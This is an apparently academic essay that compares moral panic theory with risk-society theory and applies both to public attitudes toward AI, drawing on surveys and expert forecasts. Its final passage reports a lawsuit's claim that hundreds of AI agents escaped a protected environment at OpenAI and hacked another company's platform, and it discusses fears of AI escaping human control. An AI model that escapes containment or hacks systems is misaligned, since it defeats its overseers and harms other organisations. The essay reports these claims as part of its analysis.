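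Most of the editorials and commentaries on genetically modified food that Howarth (2013) analysed in *A 'superstorm'* presented it as both a moral wrong and a physical danger. She studied the scare in four British newspaper titles that campaigned on the subject. They published more than 700 items on it between January 1998 and December 2000, and she concentrated on the editorials, which made up about a tenth. One piece, on a warning from Prince Charles, combined the charge that scientists were straying into God's territory with a fear of unforeseen consequences. A small number of texts presented the food only as a moral wrong, such as meddling with nature, and a few presented it only as a physical danger. She gives no exact figure for each group, and campaigning newspapers are likely to use every argument they have, so mixed texts may be less common elsewhere. But because single articles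 combined both concerns, the mixture was not merely a result of different papers emphasising different things.

### Are the two types still useful?

Defenders of Ungar's distinction can reply that moral panic and risk anxiety are ideal types. The German sociologist Max Weber used this term for models that deliberately exaggerate certain features of social life so that researchers can compare real cases with them. "Ideal" here means simplified, not desirable. On this view, a scare that is half panic and half risk anxiety does not count against the distinction.

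David, Rohloff and colleagues (2011), in *The Idea of Moral Panic*, come close to this position. They discuss Ragnar Lundström's comparison of newspaper stories about benefit fraud in Britain and Sweden. Swedish coverage came in waves, with the volatility of a moral panic, but it was mostly about the welfare system and had hardly any folk devils. British coverage made folk devils of individual cheats but stayed at a fairly steady, low level. David, Rohloff and colleagues accept that research may fail to confirm a tidy distinction, but argue that the concepts behind it were productive because they prompted the research. The concepts were also useful in the mixed cases above. Cavanagh needed Ungar's criteria to show that the internet scare met both sets, and Howarth had to distinguish moral arguments from physical ones to call an editorial mixed.

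The problem with this reply is that if no mixture counts against the types, no scare can be evidence that they are poor ones. A type is informative when its features tend to occur together, so that someone who knows who is being blamed can make a good guess about who raised the alarm and how long it will last. Ungar's scheme has six contrasts. If each could go either way independently of the others, there would be 64 possible combinations and no reason to single out the pure panic and the pure risk alarm. Lundström's comparison suggests that at least some of the features do not always occur together, but a handful of cases chosen because they looked interesting cannot establish how often that happens.

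Ungar's historical claim remains doubtful despite this reply. According to Howarth, Ungar first considered whether the new anxieties had appeared alongside moral panics, then argued that they had replaced them. That argument is hard to reconcile with a scare over chatroom paedophiles at the end of the 1990s, which had both a folk devil and a tabloid campaign.

How much overlap a researcher finds between panics and risk anxieties also depends on how broadly she defines a moral panic. David and colleagues report that Critcher reserves the term for cases in which elites scapegoat outsiders, which excludes many health and environmental scares, while Cohen came to accept a broader use that includes pollution and corporate and state crimes. Under Critcher's definition, BSE was a risk alarm in which people used some moral language, but under Cohen's it could also be a moral panic. It is therefore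 unsurprising that researchers who use the broader definition find overlap.

The types are more defensible as two sets of questions about the same scare. Someone who studies BSE as a moral panic will ask whether the charges were exaggerated, and may find out how old the supposedly modern feed was. Someone who studies it as a risk alarm will ask what the institutions were hiding or failing to notice. Until February 1990 the government paid farmers only half the market price for each infected animal it slaughtered. When it began paying the full price, reported cases immediately rose by 75 per cent, which Washer takes as evidence that farmers had been sending diseased cows to market.

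## Can moral regulation explain both kinds of alarm?

Sean Hier thought a single process lay behind both moral panics and risk alarms. Ungar had claimed that new anxieties were displacing the old panics. Hier replied in 2003 that a society more worried about risk would have more panics. The theory he developed in 2008 rests on moral regulation, the continuing effort to shape how people conduct themselves. He treats a moral panic as a short, intense episode within that effort.

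### From sin to harm

The first sociologists to write about moral regulation were interested in governments. In their 1985 history of the English state, Philip Corrigan and Derek Sayer argued that the state had made a particular social order seem natural and obvious to the people living under it. Mitchell Dean objected that the state was only one regulator among many. Charities, companies and families also teach people how to behave, and public agencies may contradict one another.

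Mariana Valverde, a Canadian sociologist, studied how this teaching worked between individuals. Hier (2002), in *Conceptualizing Moral Panic through a Moral Economy of Harm*, describes her contrast between two ways of helping the Victorian poor. People who gave to charity took little interest in how the poor spent the money. Philanthropists gave less money and a lot of guidance, and expected the poor to improve their character in return. The exchange also confirmed that the philanthropist was a good person. Hier took from this the idea that regulators establish their own identity through the people they try to regulate, and he thought people who denounce a folk devil do the same.

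Alan Hunt, a sociologist at Carleton University, wrote the fullest history of such campaigns, *Governing Morals* (1999), which begins with English societies for the reform of manners around 1700. According to Critcher, he found the same five elements in every project of moral regulation: agents, targets, tactics, a way of talking about the problem, and political conflict over it. Campaigners came from all sides. Religious conservatives and radical feminists both attacked pornography, while anti-racists sought laws against hate speech. Hunt disliked the term "moral panic" because he thought it was pejorative and prone to conspiracy theories, and that its users were biased in their choice of cases.

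Hunt also described a change in how campaigners justify themselves. In *Mapping New Research Directions in the Sociology of Moral Panic*, Smoczyński (2016) summarises it as the gradual replacement of moral categories by claims about the harm a wrong does to the person or to society. For example, a Victorian temperance preacher could call drunkenness a sin, whereas a health campaign today gives a weekly limit in units of alcohol and warns of liver damage. The change is one of emphasis, since Victorian campaigners also warned of disease and poverty, and people who exceed the limit today may still feel they have behaved badly.

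Ungar associated moral panics with familiar wrongs and risk alarms with scientific disputes. But if Hunt is right, campaigners can now express disapproval as a claim about risk, so researchers can't classify an alarm by its vocabulary alone.

### The drunk driver

Hier's argument begins with who is supposed to deal with risks. He drew on the criminologist Pat O'Malley, who argued that the welfare states of the mid-twentieth century treated sickness, unemployment and crime as problems for society to manage. In the last decades of the century, governments, especially in English-speaking countries, passed more of these risks to individuals. A responsible person was expected to stay healthy, keep her skills up to date and protect her own house. Handling a risk badly therefore became a sign of poor character, which is how risk becomes a moral matter in Hier's theory.

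Advice of this kind makes little sense unless there is somebody to fear. Rohloff and Wright illustrate this with Hier's example of drink-driving. An advertisement tells a woman to drink responsibly, so she arranges a lift home, partly to avoid becoming a drunk driver and partly to avoid being hit by one. The drunk driver she imagines is nobody in particular and represents a danger to everyone. At this stage, each individual is managing her own conduct, and the harm is general and anonymous.

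Some people ignore the advice, or seem to. Suppose a man with three convictions for drink-driving kills a child outside a school, and the newspapers print his name and photograph. A real person has now replaced the imagined drunk driver. The townspeople stop talking about their own drinking and demand roadside checks, longer sentences and the confiscation of cars. Individuals had been guarding against a general danger, but now the whole community is defending itself against a particular person and others like him. Hier calls this reversal a moral panic. When the case fades from the news, the advertisements are still running, and the drunk driver is again an imagined figure until the next crash.

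In his 2002 article, Hier says that the two phases also have different aims. Moral regulation is meant to reform people's character over many years, while a panic is meant to stop the folk devil from acting. People give up on reform either because the folk devil has not responded to it or because they think he never could. A panic also supplies a culprit and a remedy together, which may help explain why it can end so quickly. Hier allowed for blame to turn on the officials who speak for the victims, so his theory can accommodate Cavanagh's observation that the hunt for a folk devil in the internet scare led to questions about institutions.

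On this account, panics are neither exceptional nor irrational. They happen when routine advice appears to have failed. Hier expects more of them in a risk society because people have more risks to manage and so more opportunities to fail. This is plausible, but confirming it would require counting panics before and after governments handed these risks over to individuals, using the same definition throughout, and Hier's followers have mostly offered case studies.

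Two of the cases that Smoczyński describes fit the theory in opposite ways. In 2005, people in Britain became alarmed about young people in hooded tops. Hier and his colleagues traced the alarm to the apparent failure of efforts to make the young behave prudently in public, at a time when the country was already arguing about the government's new powers against antisocial behaviour. The people who had ignored the advice became the folk devils. After Poland joined the European Union in 2004, there was also alarm in Britain about Polish workers "stealing jobs". Ian Fitzgerald and Smoczyński argued that British workers had been under pressure to manage their own risk of unemployment, and that blaming the Poles excused their failure to do so. In this case it was the accusers who had failed to manage their risk, while the folk devils had behaved quite prudently by going where there was work. The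 theory rules out very little if a panic can follow a failure on either side.

### Which issues can become panics?

Critcher (2009) made a broader version of this objection in *Widening The Focus*. He saw merit in treating panics as an extreme form of moral regulation but thought that Hier's version risked "encompassing potentially any topic within its remit". A theory of panics should explain why most campaigns to regulate smoking, diet, exercise, sex, gambling and screen time never lead to one.

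Critcher proposed sorting issues along three dimensions: how far people see them as a threat to basic values, how far somebody has a solution to offer (usually a control measure), and how far dealing with them depends on people governing themselves. Child sexual abuse, violent crime and asylum seeking score high on the first two, so they can become panics. Smoking, obesity and sexually transmitted diseases score high only on the third. Smokers face a lot of disapproval, but hardly anyone calls them evil or wants to drive them out of society.

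Drinking shows that the dimensions apply to ways of presenting an issue more than to the issue itself. Advice to drink responsibly belongs with smoking and obesity, while the case of the man who killed a child outside a school belongs with violent crime. Critcher made a similar point about weekend binge drinking in British city centres. He wanted researchers to ask whether the drinkers endangered themselves, the services that had to deal with them, or something as abstract as public order.

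AIDS is an awkward case for this scheme. Critcher gives sexually transmitted diseases as an example of issues unlikely to cause a panic, yet he lists AIDS among the seven main applications of moral panic research. British tabloids in the 1980s called it the "gay plague". Critcher could answer that the tabloids raised its score on the first dimension by presenting the disease as a judgement on gay men. But then the score is based on what happened and could not have predicted it. A fair test would be to score a set of issues in advance and see which led to panics.

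Critcher also argued that people can define an issue as evil only if it is easily described that way, as a threat to children is, and if it affects something their society cares about. Rohloff and Wright reply that only an insider could judge whether an issue meets these conditions, and that an insider is likely to have a stake in debunking the alarm and may see no need to examine its history. The worry about history is reasonable, but an outsider could find out what a society cares about by asking its members.

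According to Smoczyński, Hier replied to Critcher that panic and regulation may overlap in practice but that researchers should keep the concepts separate. This leaves open where the boundary lies, and Lundström's comparison of newspaper stories about benefit fraud shows why it is hard to draw, since the British and Swedish coverage each mixed features of both. David and colleagues remark that the distinction seems to disappear in these two cases.

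### Panics in the long run

Rohloff and Wright judged the theory by how well it handled three problems in research on moral panics. The first, normativity, is the habit of treating the reaction as mistaken from the outset. The second, temporality, is the habit of starting with the outbreak and ignoring what led up to it. This is odd when researchers care about disproportion, because they need figures from earlier years to show that fear of crime has risen while crime has fallen.

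The third problem is whether panics are intended. Cohen described a panic that nobody had planned. But in *Policing the Crisis* (1978), Stuart Hall, Critcher and their colleagues argued that during the British alarm about mugging in 1972 and 1973, the police and courts had acted against young black men before the incidents that supposedly provoked the response, and that the alarm helped elites divert attention from an economic crisis. Researchers have tended to sort panics into planned and unplanned ones, although most probably involve people who plan a campaign but cannot control where it leads.

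Hier's theory helps with the last two problems. It connects a panic to the years of advice that came before it, and it allows the panic to start with any regulator, without anyone having planned it. Hier dealt with normativity by refusing to judge whether a reaction was right or wrong. Rohloff and Wright objected that this left no room for social criticism. They wanted researchers to investigate first, with as much detachment as possible, and criticise afterwards if the findings warranted it.

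Rohloff and Wright took this idea of detachment from the German sociologist Norbert Elias, along with a theory of history. Elias read European etiquette books from 1530 onwards and found that people increasingly restrained themselves instead of having to be restrained by others. He connected this with the growth of states that controlled violence and taxation, and with people's increasing dependence on one another. He also thought that civilised conduct could crumble quickly if danger became hard to calculate again. Rohloff and Wright treat panics as brief, partial reversals of this kind, and think a perceived danger is enough to set them off. During panics about paedophiles, for example, vigilantes appeared and legislators passed laws that might have seemed uncivilised in calmer times.

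Rohloff (2011), in *Shifting the focus?*, found this too simple, because a campaign can be cruel and improving at once. Her example was Australia, where Europeans took Aboriginal children from their families in the name of civilising them. She also rejected the division between moral and risk panics, and then applied her approach to climate change.

*Moral panic, moral regulation, and the civilizing process*, a later article in the *British Journal of Sociology*, concludes that the idea of decivilizing has added little of substance to what moral regulation already explained. That seems fair, because a researcher can postpone judgement of a reaction without accepting Elias's history of manners, and calling the reaction "decivilizing" prejudges it.

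### Responsible use of chatbots

Advice about AI chatbots often resembles advice about drinking. Companies warn users that chatbots can make mistakes and tell them to check important answers. Schools tell pupils not to let chatbots do their thinking, and parents are told to monitor their children's conversations. Such advice expects people to manage their own use, while alluding vaguely to figures such as the cheat, the addict or the careless company.

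Now suppose that a teenager comes to harm after months of conversation with a named company's chatbot, and his parents publish the transcripts. People who had been discussing how families should supervise their children start to demand that the company shut the chatbot down or keep minors off it. This is Hier's reversal, and the demand is to stop the company from acting, as he would expect. The fit is imperfect because Cohen thought that a panic needed a soft target, and a large company can afford lawyers and publicity. Identifying the reversal also doesn't establish whether the chatbot caused the harm.

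The theory explains the fear that advanced AI could kill everyone much less well. People cannot reduce their own exposure to that risk by checking a chatbot's answers. They can vote or campaign, but then they are asking institutions to act, so the first half of Hier's cycle is missing. It was also missing for the Cumbrian farmers, who could not have kept the caesium off their hills by being more prudent. Moral regulation therefore explains risk alarms best when individuals can do something about the risk themselves, but they can do very little about the dangers Ungar used as his main examples.

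Within those limits, the theory explains how a health or safety warning can turn into hostility without any change of subject, and why the same folk devils keep returning. It cannot distinguish a panic from a justified crackdown. Alarm about drunk drivers and alarm about hooded tops can both shift from individuals looking after themselves to a community defending itself against a named danger. But drunk drivers kill people, and acting against them may save lives, while a hooded top is only a piece of clothing. To judge which reaction was excessive, a researcher still has to compare each one with the harm involved.

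## Is AI feared as a threat to moral order or as a threat of physical harm?

Comparing a reaction with the harm behind it makes sense only when people are objecting to a harm, as when someone opposes autonomous weapons because they might kill the wrong people. A person who thinks it degrading to fall in love with a chatbot may still think so even if nobody is worse off. Garland used this distinction to separate the two theories. Moral panics involve "anxious disapproval of moral threats", while the dangers of a risk society produce "fearful uncertainty about material hazards".

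Some of the main concerns about AI are moral and others are about physical harm. Pupils who hand in a chatbot's essay, companies that imitate living artists and people who take an artificial companion as a partner are mostly accused of doing something dishonest, exploitative or degrading. Those who warn about autonomous weapons, AI-assisted attacks on hospital computers and systems that might escape human control mostly fear that people will die. Job loss falls between the two because it takes away people's income, which is a material harm but not an injury, and may also leave them without a purpose.

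### A test for telling them apart

Suppose a fifteen-year-old girl spends an hour every evening talking to an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner. Her parents both sign a petition to keep such products away from minors. Her mother is afraid that the chatbot will encourage her to hurt herself, while her father thinks that it only pretends to care about her and that a girl should not learn about love from a product. Researchers then follow thousands of teenagers for ten years, half with companions and half without, and find no difference in self-harm, sleep, school results or number of friends. If the mother believes the study, she no longer has a reason to object, but the father can believe it and still support the petition because his objection does not depend on the chatbot causing any of these harms.

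The test is to remove the harm and see whether the objection remains. It needs two steps, first ruling out injury and death, then ruling out other kinds of harm. A neighbour who fears that his son will never learn to make friends would still object after the first step, but would stop once the researchers also ruled out lost friendships. His objection is about how the boy's life will go, rather than physical danger or a belief that friendship with a machine is wrong in itself. Job loss is similar. If the state paid a typist her full salary for life after software replaced her, she would no longer complain about money, but she might still say that nobody needed her any more.

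The father's view rests on more than squeamishness. Reinecke and Earp, writing about AI in social roles, point out that what counts as a good relationship depends on its type, so people expect different things of a teacher, a boss, a friend and a romantic partner. The father can argue that a friend is someone who could have chosen otherwise, and that studies of sleep or school results are irrelevant to that.

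A product released last spring can't yet have a ten-year study behind it, so researchers ask people to imagine that one has found it safe. This is a weaker test than a real study, because a respondent who says she would still object may not believe that the product is safe.

### Objections that survive the test

Simon Friis and James Riley ran a version of the test with 2,357 American adults. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, participants rated a sample from 940 occupations twice, first with AI as it was and then with an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than a human. Support for automation rose from 30 per cent of occupations to 58 per cent. According to the abstract reprinted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), people still opposed automating 12 per cent of occupations because they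 found it morally repugnant. On a seven-point scale of repugnance, clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, athletes 5.52 and file clerks 2.17. A robot sprinter would hurt nobody, so the objection to automating athletes must be about the purpose of sport.

The public apparently would not hand over about 30 per cent of occupations even to a superior AI, but did not find automating them repugnant. The imagined AI gave better service but still put people out of work, so the experiment removed only some of the harm. Respondents may have been thinking of those job losses.

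*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* tested opponents of AI more directly, using representative samples of Americans. The share opposed ranged from 6 to 44 per cent depending on the use, and most opponents gave answers typical of moral conviction, such as that the consequences would not change their view. An earlier abstract of the paper names art, companionship and legal work as the uses where most opponents disregarded risks and benefits. These people are still a minority of the public. If 60 per cent of each use's opponents were immovable, they would make up about 26 per cent of the sample for the most opposed use and under 4 per cent for the least opposed.

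The newer abstract of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* also links participants' answers to their later behaviour. Researchers invited some participants back 75 and 573 days later for a task in which using AI could help them. An earlier moralisation score one standard deviation higher was associated with 42 per cent lower use of AI.

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 589 American adults on 100 uses of AI to find out why people reject particular ones. Each person saw twelve uses and ticked any of five descriptions that applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable each use was from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. About 70 people judged each use, so small differences between the percentages below mean little.

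| Use of AI | Acceptability | Called it risky | Called it unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to launch conventional missiles | 1.34 | 97% | 64% |
| Romance with an AI robot | 1.89 | 42% | 97% |
| Robot surgery with no doctor present | 1.90 | 96% | 63% |
| Romance with an AI by voice or text | 2.11 | 46% | 91% |
| AI as main source of mental health support | 3.14 | 81% | 42% |
| Driving a car with nobody on board | 3.43 | 94% | 28% |
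| Replacing a worker because AI is more efficient | 3.68 | 35% | 40% |
| Emotional support in a personal crisis | 4.25 | 37% | 58% |

People rated robot romance and unsupervised robot surgery almost equally unacceptable but described them very differently. The two objections would look the same in a poll that reported only acceptability scores. Eriksson and colleagues left academic cheating off their list because it would be wrong even without AI. This reasonable decision suggests that much of the alarm about cheating is about an old offence that AI has made easier.

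In Eriksson and colleagues' study, ratings of risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6 per cent of the variation in acceptability between uses of AI. Adding dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability raised the figure to 91.4 per cent. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked people in Germany about 71 scenarios, and PsyPost reports that risk and benefit explained over 96 per cent of the variation in how people valued them. But they asked mostly about what AI might do and how valuable that would be, which gave people little chance to express moral objections, whereas Eriksson and colleagues asked whether it was acceptable for a person or organisation to use AI in a certain way.

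Weapons attract objections of both kinds. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The last had the least support in every country. People who held on principle that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were more likely to reject it, and that principle would rule out even a weapon that never hit a civilian. Holding the principle was only weakly related to people's views of military AI in general.

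### What people expect AI to do

Most Americans believe that AI is moving too fast and will make their personal data less safe (Pew Research Center, 2026). The harms they expect are neither deaths nor moral outrages. When Pew asked people in February 2026 for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29 per cent named chatbots and 8 per cent named robots or science fiction.

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Large majorities in every age group expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years: 73 per cent of adults under 30, 74 per cent of those aged 30 to 49, 72 per cent of those aged 50 to 64 and 63 per cent of older people. People who expect fewer jobs do not necessarily fear that outcome, since someone close to retirement might not mind.

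Many people also expect AI to make them worse at things they value. In a Pew survey described in HispanicAd's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 53 per cent said AI would worsen people's ability to think creatively, and 16 per cent said AI would improve it. This worry resembles the neighbour's in the petition example because both concern how people's lives will go.

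Studies differ on how much the public worries about extinction from AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) includes a survey in which 1,850 people rated their agreement with statements about AI from 1 to 7. Among the risks, the statement that unchecked AI could pose an existential threat scored highest, at 4.91, compared with 4.78 for loss of control over our lives, 4.61 for manipulation of voters, 4.47 for military escalation and 4.16 for job losses. But participants in three online experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, which involved over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, worried more about immediate risks such as job loss and discrimination than about existential ones, according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative.

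The wording of the questions explains at least part of the difference. Respondents were asked whether AI "could" pose an existential threat, but whether it was "likely" to cause widespread job losses. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent and the chance of mass unemployment at 40 per cent should agree with the first statement and disagree with the second, yet may still worry about her job. Hoes and Gilardi also found that dramatic warnings about extinction did not reduce people's concern about present problems. The University of Zurich presents this as evidence against the common complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts the public.

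### Dread and unfamiliarity

The American psychologist Paul Slovic studied why some hazards frighten people more than their death tolls would suggest. He and his colleagues had people rate hazards on scales such as how new, how deadly and how easy to control each one was. Ratings on several of the scales rose and fell together, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such groups, to reduce the scales to two dimensions. *Mapping acceptance* describes how Slovic plotted the hazards along these dimensions on a "cognitive map".

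One dimension of risk perception is dread. According to *Factors influencing risk perception during Public Health Emergencies of International Concern (PHEIC)*, people dread a hazard when they think it is involuntary, uncontrollable and fatal or catastrophic. The other dimension is unfamiliarity, which Slovic called unknown risk. Hazards score high on this dimension if they are new, invisible, poorly understood by science and slow to take effect. Nuclear reactors score high on both dimensions, unlike bicycles, which score low on both.

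*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI and road safety, describes AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived control. Novelty adds to unfamiliarity and lack of control adds to dread, so this would put AI near nuclear power on the map. But the description is a premise of the study, not a finding. The Basel Risk Norms, introduced in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, allow a more direct comparison. They contain ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI and nuclear energy, on nine scales that cover dread, newness and how well known the risk is.

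Even a good measure of attitudes to "AI" would average over very different things. Most people have no reason to dread a program that summarises meetings. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* therefore applies Slovic's approach to separate AI tasks, and allows that people may not see AI as a hazard at all. Familiarity can change quickly. Eriksson and colleagues found that the uses people had most experience of were also the most acceptable, with correlations of about 0.7. People may accept what they have tried, or try only what they accept, but either way chatbots will probably move towards the familiar end of Slovic's map. People cannot become familiar with loss of control over advanced AI in this way, because nobody can try it first.

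Slovic's dimensions also help to distinguish moral objections from fear of physical harm. When people firmly reject a use of AI that they do not dread, the objection is probably moral. A robot boyfriend, for example, is unfamiliar, but few people would expect it to cause deaths.

### Can the two kinds of objection be separated?

People who disapprove of something often call it dangerous. According to the newer abstract of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, people with moral objections typically defended them in practical language. Hunt similarly found that campaigners had replaced talk of sin with talk of harm. Ratings of risk also depend partly on whether people like a technology. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) notes that in many fields, people rate the technologies they find useful as safer. A survey that counts every claim of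 danger as fear of physical harm will therefore overstate that fear.

Talk of danger reflects more than disapproval. Eriksson and colleagues found that people who considered a use of AI acceptable and people who considered it unacceptable largely agreed on which uses were riskier, with a correlation of 0.69. They then averaged the two groups' descriptions so that neither group's attitude could determine the result. The five qualities still predicted 46.6 per cent of the variation in acceptability, about half the original figure.

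Garland observed that reactions to risk typically begin with threats to life and health but often end by questioning the morality of ways of life. For example, a campaign over one teenager's safety could end with people asking what kind of society leaves its children to confide in machines. The test still works in such cases, but researchers would have to repeat it, because the answers in the first month may differ from those a year later.

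People can fear extinction from AI as a physical harm, even though it would also destroy moral order more completely than any youth gang could, by ending every family, church and legal system. In a moral panic, people fear that society will carry on with the wrong values, but a person can be afraid of dying without thinking that anyone's values have declined. Similarly, a burst dam that drowned a village would end its customs, but villagers worried about the dam would still see it as an engineering problem first.

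The point is stronger for catastrophes that people survive. Existential risk includes a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future as well as extinction. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, discusses scenarios of gradual disempowerment, in which AI takes over work and economic decisions, fills the culture with its own content and runs a state in which citizens have no say. He doubts this would happen, because the scenarios leave out the conflict and resistance that such changes would provoke. But if it did happen, and everyone ended up healthy and well fed but irrelevant, many people would still object. This part of the fear of advanced AI is therefore moral, even though it comes from the same debate as warnings of extinction.

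Sociologists developed the theory of moral panic to explain objections like the father's. In the surveys, these centre on companions, art and a small group of occupations. The number of people who share them varies with the use and the question. Ninety-seven per cent of those asked called romance with an AI robot unnatural, but in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* no use drew opposition from more than 44 per cent. Such an objection becomes a panic only if people turn hostile towards a culprit. Beck meant his theory for fears like the mother's, and it also covers cyberattack, loss of control and much of the case against autonomous weapons. Job loss, which large majorities of Americans expect, fits neither theory well. Beck thought disputes over income belonged to industrial society and its older politics of "goods", which would include a worker's fear of losing her wages to a machine.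 The theory of moral panic is more useful when she says that a life without work would be worthless.

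## Do expert disagreement and scattered blame make AI a risk society issue?

Someone who fears that advanced AI will kill people fears the kind of harm Beck wrote about. But in a risk society, experts also disagree about the danger, and institutions pass the blame for it among themselves. AI experts disagree by decades about timing. It is harder to judge whether blame is scattered, because in November 2026 four nonprofit groups asked a Californian court to stop five named companies.

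### How far apart the forecasts are

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives the views of a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. Among other things, the institute asked the panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. It defined AGI as a system on sale that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

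The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a one in four chance by 2039 and three in four by 2065. These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so someone who gave the median answer to both parts would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 per cent.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects far more and far sooner. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI.

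| Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI as defined above | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

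Different definitions cannot explain the gap, because Lifland and colleagues give the earlier date for the harder achievement. An AI that beat top experts at virtually everything would also beat a 90th-percentile professional, though it might cost too much to meet the institute's definition.

The two forecasts differ partly because they were made six months apart. In that time METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues call this report the biggest single influence on their new dates. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up at less than 4 per cent, even in their most aggressive model. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, so the new dates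 depend heavily on an uncertain estimate about one company.

AI progress has also surprised the institute's panel. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best AI systems had an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour and a half. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a little over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that members of the AI Futures Project moved their forecast dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

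Experts can still disagree after measurement improves. In August 2025, METR (2025) observed that people still disagreed significantly about what tests of AI's research ability implied, and surveyed eight experts and ten superforecasters to find out where they differed. Similarly, scientists could agree on the radiation dose from Chernobyl and still disagree about how many deaths it caused.

Governments have tried to establish what is known about AI's risks. The first full International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared in January 2025. It recorded that some experts thought a loss of human control over AI implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The report described an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may choose useless measures, while one that waits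 for strong evidence may act too late. The second edition, in February 2026, warned that tests before release do not reliably show how a system will behave in use. People downstream of the chemical plants in the river example faced the same dilemma, although they knew which solvent to study.

### What the experts disagree about

Experts can also disagree in a moral panic, so it matters what they disagree about. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted in 2025) used large language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an American interview programme, said about AI risk between 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each argument into premises and sorted them into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments and looked for "root" disagreements, which do not depend on any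 others.

On existential risk, 40.1 per cent of the root disagreements were about causes, 25.7 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about current facts and only 11.1 per cent about values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly the technology will develop and whether anyone could recover from a failure. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, and thinks that people's own AI assistants will block manipulative systems much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and says that humanity would get no second chance.

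The argument over jobs was even more about the future, with forecasts making up 47.8 per cent of the roots of disagreement. By contrast, a third of the disagreements about AI companions were about values. Andrew Huberman, a neuroscientist, did not dispute the evidence that a chatbot could reduce loneliness, but he doubted that its company was what lonely people needed. The share of disagreements about values was higher than Koçak and colleagues would have expected from how much the speakers talked about values in general, but the sample included few arguments about companions and the difference was not statistically significant.

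The contrast supports separating the mother's fear from the father's objection in the case of the fifteen-year-old. It also places existential risk on the risk society side of Ungar's contrast about knowledge. The sample is biased because one host chose the guests and his programme favours scientific and technical argument. People who objected to AI on religious grounds, for example, would have been less likely to appear. Some guests were commentators on the field rather than experts in it.

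Ungar had in mind disputes that nobody could soon settle, but part of the AI dispute may be settled by the start of 2028. If no company slows down and there is still no superhuman AI researcher by then, Lifland and colleagues will have predicted one too early. But LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether people could control advanced AI, and the arrival of one such system would not show whether people could control the next.

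Another weakness of expert disagreement as a sign of a risk society is that an industry can manufacture it. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, recalls a meeting of American cigarette executives at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. They decided to ask for more evidence on smoking rather than directly attack the evidence against it. A sociologist who saw only the resulting debate might have mistaken a commercial strategy for honest uncertainty. The AI industry is a stranger case because several company leaders have told the public that their own products may be catastrophic.

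### Where the blame goes

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an account of how, in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a supposedly protected environment at OpenAI and hacked into another company's platform. According to the complaint, OpenAI did not find out for days. Four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, filed the complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on 12 November.

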